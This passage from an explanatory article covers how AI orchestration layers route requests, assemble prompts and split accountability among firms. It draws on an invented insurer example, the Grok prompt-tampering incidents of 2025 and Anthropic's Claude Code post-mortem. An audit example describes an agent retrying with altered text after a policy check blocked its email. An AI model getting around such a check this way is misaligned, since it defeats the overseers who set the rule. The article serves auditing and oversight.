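# Accountability and auditability when an orchestration layer chooses an AI model's instructions

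## What is an orchestration layer, and who writes a model's instructions?

An orchestration layer is the software between a person using an AI product and the language model that produces the answer. It chooses the model, assembles the text the model receives, adds documents and tools, and passes the result back. A customer who types a question into a company's help window may be dealing with four or five firms, and the firm that trained the model may have written little of the text that steers the answer.

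Products of this kind are common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 deployed agents, meaning systems in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. Of the 22 respondents who answered a question about combining models, 59% said their deployed system used several. Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used off-the-shelf models without further training, partly because a customised model needs costly retraining whenever its provider releases a new version. In the survey, 79% wrote their prompts by hand, with or without a model's help. The percentages are rough because the sample leans towards the researchers' own networks, but they suggest that for many products the text given to the model is the main thing the builder can change.

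### What the model receives

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it receives a whole chat as one such sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, describes how this works. The application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content. A template then turns the list into a single sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each message begins and ends. These markers can differ even between models built from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, and using the wrong ones makes a model perform drastically worse. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The application can also write the first words of the answer and have the model continue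 from them.

The complete text that goes into one such call, after the software has filled in every template, document and memory, is the rendered prompt.

Developers train their models to give messages different weight depending on their role labels. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules and system messages first, then messages from the company building the application, then messages from the user. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default. But the application sets the labels, and the model cannot independently check them. OpenAI's customers can send any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that no model produced. The "user" role is also a catch-all for data. According to OpenAI, a model behind a customer's application cannot detect whether a separate end user exists.

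Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, likewise bases a party's standing on its role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity it is. It also says Claude should follow odd-looking instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. Its example is an airline that forbids its assistant to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't mistake a remark about storms for advice on delays. This approach makes commercial sense, but it also means Claude will probably follow a mistaken instruction that looks like ordinary business.

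Users may not know that any standing instructions exist, and OpenAI's business customers may not know of system messages that OpenAI has inserted. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software cuts part of it, and the user may not know which part. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeats a promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in the company's own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principle but does not require it.

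In general use, a system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's words and usually hidden from the user, but terms vary between companies. OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages and labels the application builder's text "developer". Anthropic calls the application builder the "operator", and the operator's text goes in the system prompt.

### The parts and the companies behind them

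Besides the system prompt, a typical layer has a router, which decides which model, prompt or agent handles a request. A search component fetches passages from a document store and adds them to the prompt, and a memory component does much the same with notes from earlier conversations. Tools are programs that the model can call, for instance to look up a booking or send an email. The layer runs the program and adds the result to the conversation before calling the model again. A sub-agent is another model call, or series of calls, that handles part of the job for the first model. Under Anthropic's scheme, sub-agents treat the first model as an operator or user, and the first model treats what they send back as information rather than instructions. The harness is the code around a given model that manages its context, tools and settings.

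A different company can fill each role in the system, or one company can fill several. The model developer trains the model. The host, which may be the developer or a cloud company, runs it on its servers. The orchestration platform supplies the routing and prompt-assembly software. The integrator builds a product on top of these, the deployer uses that product on its customers, staff or the public, and the user types the question.

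*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found such chains in most of them. Its example of a business product is HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies build agents by filling in fields in ready-made prompt templates. Breeze picks the model automatically, and only from OpenAI's models. HubSpot and its business customer both contribute to the resulting agent, and neither can fully see or control the other's contribution.

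### An invented example: the travel insurer

In this invented case, a travel insurer buys a claims assistant from an integrator. The assistant runs on a third company's orchestration platform, which routes requests between two models, each hosted by its own developer, A or B. On 14 April a customer asks whether they can still claim for a suitcase damaged on the flight home on 3 March. The insurer's current policy allows 60 days, so the answer should be yes.

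1. The insurer's app sends the question and the policy number to the assistant.
2. The platform's router classes the question as simple and picks Developer B's model, which is cheaper than Developer A's.
3. The platform assembles the rendered prompt: the integrator's system prompt, two lines that the insurer once typed into a settings form, a memory note about a chat in February, and the question.
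4. The model calls a tool that looks up the trip dates in the insurer's database.
5. The model hands the time limit to a sub-agent, here a second call to the same model with narrower instructions. The platform's search component fetches a passage of policy wording for it, and the sub-agent returns one line.
6. The model produces an answer, a formatting step shortens it, and the customer reads that the deadline has passed.

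Any of several faults could produce that sentence, and the customer's screen would look the same in every case. The search may have fetched last year's wording, which allowed only 30 days. The memory note may contain the date of an earlier trip. The integrator may have edited the template and left a sample deadline in it, or the sub-agent may have quoted the limit for another type of claim. Developer B's model may have miscounted, or the formatting step may have cut a condition.

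| Part (invented example) | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Platform | Platform |
| System prompt | Integrator, apart from the insurer's two lines | Integrator and platform; the insurer sees its own lines |
| Policy documents | Insurer | Insurer; the platform sees the passage fetched |
| Memory note | Platform | Platform |
| Trip dates | Insurer | Insurer and platform |
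| Sub-agent's instructions | Integrator's template and the first model's output | Platform |
| Rendered prompt | Platform | Platform; it also passes through Developer B's servers |
| Model | Developer B | Developer B |

Different contracts would change some of these cells. In the example, the insurer's name is on the answer, and the insurer knows the right deadline but cannot see the text sent to the model. The platform can see nearly all of that text but has no particular reason to know that "30 days" is wrong.

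### Why testing the model alone misses part of the system

If Developer B had tested its model thoroughly before release, including on date arithmetic and reading insurance policies, the results would have been useful to the insurer. But the tests would not have covered four of the six possible faults: the search, the memory note, the template and the formatting step.

Anna Neumann and Jatinder Singh's 2025 workshop paper, *Caught in the Cascade*, describes "middle layers" such as memory, system prompts, knowledge bases and safety filters, each of which changes what the next one receives. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical mental-health chatbot. A user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed," and the memory component adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Because of those messages, the therapeutic guidelines switch to a workplace protocol, and a safety filter then combines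 the signals and escalates the case as potential burnout. An audit of the model would show that it can recognise distress, and an audit of the finished application would show the final intervention, but neither would show how a passing remark became a high-priority case. The escalation might be the right outcome, as Neumann and Singh acknowledge, but nobody can judge it without knowing how the layers combined.

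Their follow-up, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, uses "cascade" for this process, in which components interact through their inputs and outputs. It sorts the components' changes by type. Some add information, as document search does, and some alter how the model processes it, as a system prompt does. Others add details about the user, suppress content, or change the presentation. The insurer's assistant involves nearly all of these in one short exchange. In a comparison that Neumann and Singh borrow, one can pick the bad ingredient out of a salad, but in a blended soup it may be impossible to say which ingredient tastes off, and the fault may lie in the combination. What counts as a single component also depends on access. An outside auditor sees a content-moderation service as one component, while the company that runs it sees a model, several filters and a review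 queue.

Both are position papers based on hypothetical cases and a survey of existing audits. They don't measure how often a cascade causes harm or how large the effects are, and they don't show that end-to-end testing fails to detect errors. Someone who asked the insurer's assistant a few hundred dated questions could well catch the wrong deadline, but would still need access to the middle of the system to learn why the answer was wrong or which company has to fix it.

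Published documentation does little to fill the gap. Only four of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined had a system card (a developer's account of a system's design and testing) for the agent itself rather than the underlying model. The researchers looked only at public information, so companies may have more documentation that they keep private. But buyers rely largely on public information and their contracts. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give regulators and buyers false assurance.

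### Accountability, auditability and transparency

After the wrong answer, the customer, the insurer and a regulator may want different things, and people often confuse the three words for them. Accountability means that someone must explain an outcome and answer for it. Auditability means that an independent person can check what happened. Transparency means that somebody has disclosed information about the system, whether or not it is useful.

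The insurer could apologise and pay the claim the same afternoon. That would be a real form of accountability, and it would require no records or disclosure, but the fault would remain and could affect the next customer.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. It concludes that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". That conclusion depends partly on the definition, since in the everyday sense an insurer can be accountable for a loss that nobody can explain. But if the aim is to hold the company whose component failed accountable, Nian and colleagues are right that this requires evidence. They give an auditor five questions to settle: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible,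 and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

Auditors need to know the context of an agent's actions as well as the actions themselves. In one example, an agent looks up customer records and sends an email, and the log shows both actions. The log omits that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, that the agent tried again with altered text, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those facts, an auditor cannot tell whether the email passed the check the first time or the agent got around the rule on a retry.

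A system can be auditable without anyone being answerable for what it does. If the platform kept a full trace, the linked record of every step, and let an outside examiner read it in confidence, the examiner might find last year's policy wording within minutes. But the customer would be no better off if every contract in the chain disclaimed liability for the other companies' components and no law overrode those terms. The public would also learn nothing, because the examiner's access was confidential.

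Companies can also be transparent without letting outsiders trace a particular case. The integrator might publish its system prompt, and both developers might publish long safety reports, but outsiders still could not find out which passage the search fetched on 14 April.

An auditor needs more than a log to check a particular claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) lists what someone must settle before the check begins: the policy, the scope of the claim, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. Suppose the invented insurer announces that its assistant never turns away an insurance claim filed on time. An auditor would need to know which policy wording counts, which conversations the announcement covers, which company wrote each record, and how to count the days. The insurer can supply the wording and the counting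 rule, but most of the records are on the platform's servers, so it cannot prove its announcement without another company's help.

That dependence is a general feature of such systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, finds that responsibility for the risks of agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. It concludes that none of them can ensure on its own that an agent is reliable.

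## How does the layer choose the model and build the prompt?

In the invented insurer's case, the platform's router classified the customer's question as simple and sent it to the cheaper model. Platforms make that judgment in several ways, from a one-line rule to a machine-learning model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. An auditor needs to know which method a platform uses, because each method uses different parts of a request and makes mistakes on different requests. The layer then builds the prompt. The two steps affect each other because the chosen model limits how long the prompt can be, and some routers choose the instructions as well as the model.

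### Rules, load balancing and text matching

The simplest router is a fixed rule. For example, according to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5, when a user reaches a usage limit, ChatGPT switches their chats to a "mini" version of the model until the limit resets. Anyone who knew the limit and the user's message count could work out which model answered.

Other rules use the prompt's text. TrueFoundry, which sells routing software, has a default classifier that searches the prompt for a fixed set of signals and sorts it into a tier, each with its own model. The company concedes that this method measures a prompt's form rather than its true difficulty. The insurance customer's question, for example, is one short sentence, but its answer depends on a date, a policy edition and a claim type.

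Load balancing ignores the content of a request. A platform may split traffic by fixed weights, keep some models in reserve, or pick whichever model responds fastest. LiteLLM, which makes similar software, lets a customer list several models for one tier and picks among them at random. Its sample configuration puts an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model in the same pool, so two people who type identical questions could get answers from different developers' models. LiteLLM can keep a conversation on the model that handled its first message, but customers have to turn that option on.

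Text-similarity matching uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The builder writes sample questions for each route, and the router sends a new question down the route whose samples it most resembles. This can work better than rules. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* compared both methods across three Gemini models, with both set to cut costs by about 58%. The similarity router got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right, and the rules got 71. The rules did not significantly beat a control that kept the same spending but shuffled which request went to which model, so their complexity score apparently added very little.

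Consumer Reports' *A Responsible Approach to Generative AI Development* gives an unusually open account of a similarity router in a real product, a prototype shopping assistant. Consumer Reports is a US nonprofit that tests consumer goods. The article is undated but probably from May or June 2024, since it treats OpenAI's GPT-4o as newly released and gives June as the expected date for the assistant's beta version. The assistant had three routers. One identified what the user wanted (a product, facts about a product, or facts about a category), another identified the category, such as mattresses or dishwashers, and the third caught common questions that had a canned answer. Each was right about 85 to 90% of the time on the team's test set.

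A team that tests each router separately would not learn from those figures how often the whole chain works. If a request needed all three routers and their errors were independent, all three would be right 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 61% of the time at the lower figure and 73% at the higher one. The errors may not be independent, however. If the routers all failed on the same requests, the joint figure could be as high as 85 to 90%, and if their errors never overlapped, it would fall to between 55 and 70%. Some requests don't need all three routers, and a wrong route can still lead to a usable answer.

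### Classifiers, safety filters and cascades

A trained classifier learns its categories from examples. Cloudflare introduced one in *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026). It scores each request on complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Practitioners have questioned whether the "stakes" score stays reliable in a long agent session. The worry seems reasonable, because after twenty steps of work on a refund, the next message might be just "confirm", which doesn't indicate the stakes on its own.

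Classifiers also differ in how much of the request they read. TrueFoundry's ignores earlier turns, the assistant's replies and tool messages, and it scans at most 8,000 characters of user text and 2,000 of system text. Microsoft's router analyses the system message, tool definitions and conversation history too, but Microsoft's *How to run evals for the model router* (2026) warns that it ignores pictures. If the insurer's customer sent a photograph of the suitcase with the words "Is this covered?", Microsoft's router would choose a model from the text alone.

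Because Microsoft's router reads the system message, an integrator who edits that message may also change which model answers. An auditor who compares outputs before and after the edit could mistake the effect of a new model for the effect of the new wording.

LiteLLM reported in September 2026 that one classifier put requests in the expected tier 95% of the time, against 73.75% for Anthropic's small Haiku model. The people who wrote the synthetic test prompts also decided the expected tiers, without independent review. The test therefore measures agreement with one team's view of which questions are hard, and doesn't show whether the cheaper model would have answered well.

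A safety classifier checks whether a request is dangerous rather than how difficult it is. Consumer Reports ran every question through OpenAI's moderation service, which checks for content such as hate speech and self-harm, and blocked flagged questions before they reached a language model. A layer can also send a flagged request to a different model, as happens with some requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

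In a cascade, the layer tries a cheap model first and moves to a stronger one only if the first answer looks inadequate. This lets the layer judge an actual answer instead of guessing how good one would be. But hard requests incur the cost of both models, as the blog post *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* explains. The method also depends on a reliable sign that the cheap model's answer failed, which is missing when that model confidently states a wrong deadline.

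### The threshold rule

A learned quality predictor estimates how likely the expensive model is to give the better answer to a particular question. The standard account is from Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*. The models in it are now old, but the rule is still a good guide to how such routers work:

- If P(strong model wins | question) ≥ α, use the strong model.
- Otherwise, use the weak model.

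Here P is the predicted probability and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. Suppose four questions have predicted probabilities of 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80. With α at 0.25, three go to the strong model. With α at 0.50, only the last does, which lowers the bill. The third question now goes to the weak model even though the router gives the strong model a 45% chance of doing better. If the prediction is accurate, 45 of every 100 such customers get a worse answer than they could have had. The operator accepts this when setting α, without the customers knowing.

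To train the predictor, Ong and colleagues used about 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They sorted the models into ten tiers by their scores on the site, counting the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. A vote between a strong and a weak model then showed whether the strong one won. Because votes were still scarce, they added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, for roughly $700. For some tests, they instead added questions with known correct answers. Except on those questions, "wins" means that a person or GPT-4 preferred the answer, whether or not it was correct.

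They tried four kinds of predictor. One gives extra weight to past votes on similar questions. Another, matrix factorisation, is borrowed from recommendation systems and learns a score for each pairing of model and question. The other two are language models, one small and one larger, fine-tuned to output the probability.

Ong and colleagues then varied α and measured how much of the quality gap between Mixtral 8x7B (weak) and GPT-4 (strong) each router recovered. The measure is

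gap recovered = (router's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score − weak model's score).

A router that sends everything to the weak model scores 0 and one that sends everything to GPT-4 scores 1. The table gives the share of requests that had to go to GPT-4, for the best router on each test and for one that chose at random.

| Test | Half the gap: best router | Half the gap: random | 80% of the gap: best router | 80% of the gap: random |
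|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (open-ended questions) | 13% | 49% | 31% | 78% |
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 35% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34% | 50% | 63% | 80% |

Ong and colleagues assumed prices of $24.70 per million tokens for GPT-4 and $0.24 for Mixtral, so the cost is almost proportional to the share of calls that go to GPT-4. If requests are of similar length, recovering half the quality gap between the two models on MT Bench would cost about 14% as much as using GPT-4 for everything, and recovering 80% would cost about 32%, so the cost rises faster than the quality.

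The MT Bench result is impressive, but the gap between the weak model and GPT-4 was small. The router scored 8.8 at the halfway point and GPT-4 scored 9.3, so the weak model must have scored about 8.3. The savings on the other two tests were much smaller. Routers trained only on Chatbot Arena votes did little or no better than chance on both. Adding around 1,500 MMLU-style questions, less than 2% of the training data, improved their MMLU results a lot. Ong and colleagues conclude that a router does best when its training data resembles the questions it will face. They also found that routers with the same training data could differ widely on the same test, and could not explain why. The invented insurer can therefore learn little from a router's general benchmark score about how well it would handle baggage claims.

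### What commercial routers do now

Commercial routers mostly let users adjust α only indirectly, through a setting with a plainer name. Microsoft's Foundry service offers three modes. For example, the router might predict a quality of 100 for the best model, 98.5 for a mid-priced one and 95 for a cheap one. Quality mode picks the best model regardless of price. Balanced mode, the default, picks the cheapest model within roughly 1 to 2% of the best, here the mid-priced one. Cost mode widens the range to about 5 or 6% and picks the cheap one. Microsoft trained the router on hundreds of thousands of examples. The response includes the name of the model that answered.

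Amazon's router, described in AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock*, chooses between two models from the same family. The customer picks one as the default, which AWS calls the "fallback model", and sets a "response quality difference". At 10%, the router uses the other model only if it predicts that model's answer will be 10% better. The predictor works best in English and cannot learn from how well answers turn out in the customer's own application.

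The set of models behind a router also changes. Microsoft's pool had 28 models in May 2026, and its catalogue entry has since listed newer ones, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. New models are added to the default pool automatically. A customer can prevent this by specifying a list of permitted models, but according to InfoQ (2026), most teams have probably never changed that setting.

OpenAI has changed its approach to routing more than once. GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a router that chose among several variants, though many users had assumed it was a single model. Fortune (2025) reported that many people blamed the router for the poor reception. Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan to its reasoning models. Automatic choice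 has since spread to ChatGPT's always-on agents, called Dots, which pick a model for each task and can use several for one job, according to Sood (2026) in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*.

Vendors' own figures suggest that routing saves money, but the amount depends heavily on the questions. LiteLLM compared its router with sending everything to Claude Opus 5. On 220 prompts from six public benchmarks, the router cost 40.4% less and passed 91.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for Opus 5, a difference of about six prompts. On a larger set of 8,399 questions, it cost 74.5% less but kept only 87.3% of the quality. However, in *Everyone is building LLM routers, we deprecated ours*, Perez (2026) explains why the software company Manifest withdrew its router and now recommends a single well-tested model for most uses.

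Routing errors are hard to notice in normal operation because a bad route produces a slightly worse answer rather than an error message, and nobody sees what the other model would have written. tianpan.co's *Your Model Router Is a Load Balancer That Cannot See the Load* (2026) contrasts this with spam filtering, where users report the messages that get through and the filter learns from them. The obvious remedy is to run both models on a sample of requests. Microsoft publishes a free tool that does something close to this, comparing the router's answers with those of a fixed model on the customer's own prompts. A third model judges each pair of answers in both orders, because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

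### How the layer assembles the prompt

Once the router has picked a model, the layer has to fit the prompt to it. Microsoft warns that a prompt sent to its router is sure to fit only if it is short enough for the smallest model in the pool. A longer prompt succeeds only if the router chooses a model with room for it.

The layer usually builds the prompt from a template, a text with gaps for details such as the customer's name and the date. Many templates also have conditional blocks, paragraphs that the software includes only in certain cases. Consumer Reports' assistant in effect worked this way, because its custom instructions depended on the intent and topic the routers had identified. A routing error there could produce the wrong instructions even if the layer had chosen the right model.

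Each optional paragraph in a template doubles the number of possible system prompts. If the invented integrator's template has five (for baggage, medical claims, complaints, minors and customers abroad), there are 2⁵ = 32 versions before the software adds any facts about the customer. The integrator's staff may have read only three or four of them in full.

Next, the layer retrieves text for the prompt. Consumer Reports split its articles into chunks, stored an embedding of each, and gave the model the chunks whose embeddings were closest to that of the user's question. This method finds relevant text but does not check whether it is still in force. In the invented case, last year's policy is almost identical to this year's except for the number of days, so a similarity search would rank the two about equally. The software needs a separate filter on the policy's date.

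*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) describes an assistant that writes investment briefings on 25 listed Korean companies. Ordinary code first works out which company the question concerns, reconciling aliases and stock-market identifiers. It then collects filings, market data, news and background pages, and selects a small number of approved claims about the company, each tied to a source document. The code also plans the answer, and the model mainly supplies the phrasing. The code checks the result before the reader sees it, and records whether each source was live, a stand-in or an error. Most of what would otherwise be in a long prompt is in the code, where a reviewer can read it.

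The layer also adds memory notes to the prompt and compacts the text when it gets too long. Microsoft suggests shortening a prompt by summarising it, keeping only the relevant parts, or storing the documents elsewhere and retrieving only the passages needed. An InfoQ article on agent design recommends that the layer also let information expire, and lists stale data among the common faults.

Every method of shortening loses information, and in a summary the loss may not be visible. Suppose the customer in the example had chatted for an hour before asking about the deadline, and the layer had condensed the chat to "customer reports a suitcase damaged on the flight home". This summary omits the flight date, 3 March, and nothing in it indicates that a date is missing. The model might then use a date from the memory note about an earlier trip.

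### When a model writes the instructions

If a model wrote that summary, part of the prompt has no human author. In systems with several agents, a model can write the instructions too.

Anthropic described such a system in June 2025 in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. When a user asks the research feature a question, a lead agent (Claude Opus 4 at the time) makes a plan and saves it to memory in case the conversation exceeds the model's context limit. The lead agent then creates several sub-agents, which run on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and writes each one a task description. The sub-agents search in parallel and report back, and the lead agent decides whether to assign more work. A separate agent adds the citations at the end.

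Anthropic's engineers wrote the lead agent's prompt, but the lead agent wrote the sub-agents' instructions. In early versions, these were short, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent writes new instructions for every question, so the engineers changed its prompt rather than correcting individual instructions. The new prompt told it to give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task limits. Anthropic reported that the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on its internal research test, but also that small changes to the lead agent could change the sub-agents' behaviour unpredictably.

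Authorship of the task description is therefore shared. A person decided what a good description should contain, a model wrote the actual one, and the user's question shaped its subject and wording. In the invented insurer's case, the first model might instruct the sub-agent to "find the time limit for baggage claims" and leave out the word "damaged". The search could then return the limit for delayed baggage. An auditor would not find that instruction in any file the integrator wrote, because it existed only during that request.

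### How far system prompts change outputs

All this matters only if the standing instructions substantially affect the answers. *Position is Power* (2025), by Neumann and Singh with Elisabeth Kirsten and Muhammad Bilal Zafar, tested part of this question. It put the same descriptions of 50 demographic groups in either the system prompt or the user's message, then compared the results across six commercial models. The position alone significantly changed both how the models portrayed people and what they decided about them.

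In an orchestration layer, the platform's engineers decide whether a memory note such as "customer is 74 and uses a wheelchair" goes into the system prompt or next to the customer's question, and they probably think of this as a formatting choice. But the study shows that an auditor needs to know where text appeared in the prompt as well as what it said. The study does not show that one position is always fairer, and it covers demographic details rather than instructions in general. Later models may also behave differently.

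To test how far written instructions can be relied on, Ahn and Kim kept the model fixed and changed only how they enforced their rules, which barred the assistant from recommending investments and revealing internal records. Some violations reached the reader with written instructions alone, but none did with checks in the code, and the assistant still gave a useful answer in all 120 test cases. An external safety filter also stopped the violations, but it refused so often that useful answers fell to 88 of 120. In a separate test with three different models, the code's own checks passed in all 270 runs. The failures were in the text the models wrote, and the code caught and recorded them.

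This was a small test of the researchers' own system, in scenarios they had fixed in advance, so the perfect scores probably overstate how well it works. The comparison is still useful because it shows the difference between a rule that a model usually follows and one that the software enforces. The invented integrator could put "always apply the current 60-day limit" in the system prompt, and the model might follow it in most conversations. Alternatively, its code could calculate the deadline from the trip date and the policy in force, then give the model the date to pass on.

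## What happens when the instructions change but the model does not?

A company can change how an AI product behaves overnight by editing the text or settings around the model, without changing the model or its name. xAI did this with Grok in 2025, and Anthropic did it with Claude Code in 2026. Both companies later published explanations, and outsiders had collected enough evidence to check parts of those explanations.

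### Grok, May 2025

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. One version of Grok replies publicly to posts on X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in reply to unrelated questions. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, people had asked about a baseball player's salary history, a wrestling match, and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service.

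The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the pattern that same day, and that CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it. The replies were public and far off topic, so people could see that something had changed without access to xAI's systems. Finding out what had changed was harder. Outsiders could ask the bot, but several replies mentioned an instruction to treat the theory as real, while its reply to CNBC denied any such programming. A model's account of its own instructions is generated text like any other, so neither answer settled the matter. X also appears to have deleted many of the replies, which were the main public evidence.

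xAI posted its explanation on Thursday night, Gizmodo reported, less than two days after the edit. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had changed the reply bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it had got around the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI had since reversed the edit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). But as VentureBeat pointed out, the company did not name the person, describe exactly what had changed, or explain how the edit got past review.

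On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the same edit, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". However, the published version of that instruction came from Grok itself. An auditor with the missing text could have tested its effect on Grok's answers about the Holocaust.

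xAI had been through something similar in February 2025, when a prompt edit made Grok leave out sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. Two unapproved edits in about three months suggest that xAI's controls were weak, whoever was responsible for each one. If a single person can change a live prompt in the middle of the night, review is only a custom.

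After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed. Outsiders can easily track only the first promise.

### Did xAI keep publishing its prompts?

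xAI published Grok's prompts for a while, with gaps. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a prompt that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The software developer Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this text did not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating them by hand, and Willison suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically. xAI did publish some of its fixes that month. Willison (2025) quotes one, which told Grok not to rely on web searches for questions about its own identity.

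In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly publishing its system prompts and found no such disclosure by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for their leading systems. But that autumn xAI's GitHub page dated its last update to 2 September and showed 25 proposed changes still open. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, which tracks xAI's collection, dated the latest change to six months earlier and rated the collection inactive. By then, outsiders had extracted a prompt for a newer model, Grok 4.2, and *System Prompts Leaks* includes it. In April 2026, Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

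xAI therefore seems to have stopped updating the prompts around the end of 2025. Even a current collection would have left two things open: whether a published prompt is the one in use, and what else steers the answers. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

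Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness that lets a Claude model read and edit a programmer's files. From early March 2026, users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's post-mortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that other companies use to build their own agents. They did not affect Anthropic's API, through which customers call the models directly.

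The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting governs how long the model thinks. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic had found in tests that medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster. Most users kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and called it the wrong trade-off.

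The second change concerned the model's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic caches recently processed prompts, which makes the next call cheaper, but the cached copy expires when a session is idle, so after an hour's break the whole conversation must be processed again. On 26 March, Anthropic began dropping old reasoning from such sessions to shorten the text. The software should have done this once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. The conversation still contained the model's edits but not the reasons for them, so the model repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

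The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to write at length, so Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Combined with other prompt edits, this hurt code quality. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Anthropic told users about only the first of these changes at the time. It announced the lower effort setting on 4 March in its *Changelog*, a public list of updates, and explained it in a dialog in the product. The *Changelog* entries for 26 March, 10 April and 16 April do not mention the reasoning bug, its repair or the length line. The notes for the 20 April version include a fix for misaligned columns in Devanagari script, but not the removal of the length line.

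### Why the decline looked random

The three changes reached different people at different times. The table applies Anthropic's dates to four hypothetical Claude Code users, all on the Team plan and using Opus 4.6.

| Hypothetical user | 10 March | 1 April | 13 April | 18 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort, no long breaks | Lower effort | Lower effort | No problem | Length line |
| Default effort, long breaks | Lower effort | Lower effort and lost reasoning | No problem | Length line |
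| Chose high effort, no long breaks | No problem | No problem | No problem | Length line |
| Chose high effort, long breaks | No problem | Lost reasoning | No problem | Length line |

On 1 April, four colleagues using the same model and the same software could have had four different experiences, depending on whether they took breaks and whether they had chosen high effort. The one who took no breaks and had chosen high effort might have seen no problems and doubted the others' reports. A fortnight later those problems would have gone, but a new one arrived on 16 April. Anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 that day got a new model and a new instruction together, and could not easily have told their effects apart.

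Anthropic wrote that it had trouble at first distinguishing the reports from the usual variation in user feedback. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (16 April 2026) mentioned the possibility that people had got used to the tool and were noticing its flaws. Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power, which it denied. Lower effort saves computing power as well as time, so outsiders can't tell from the change itself why Anthropic made it.

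### How users and Anthropic found the causes

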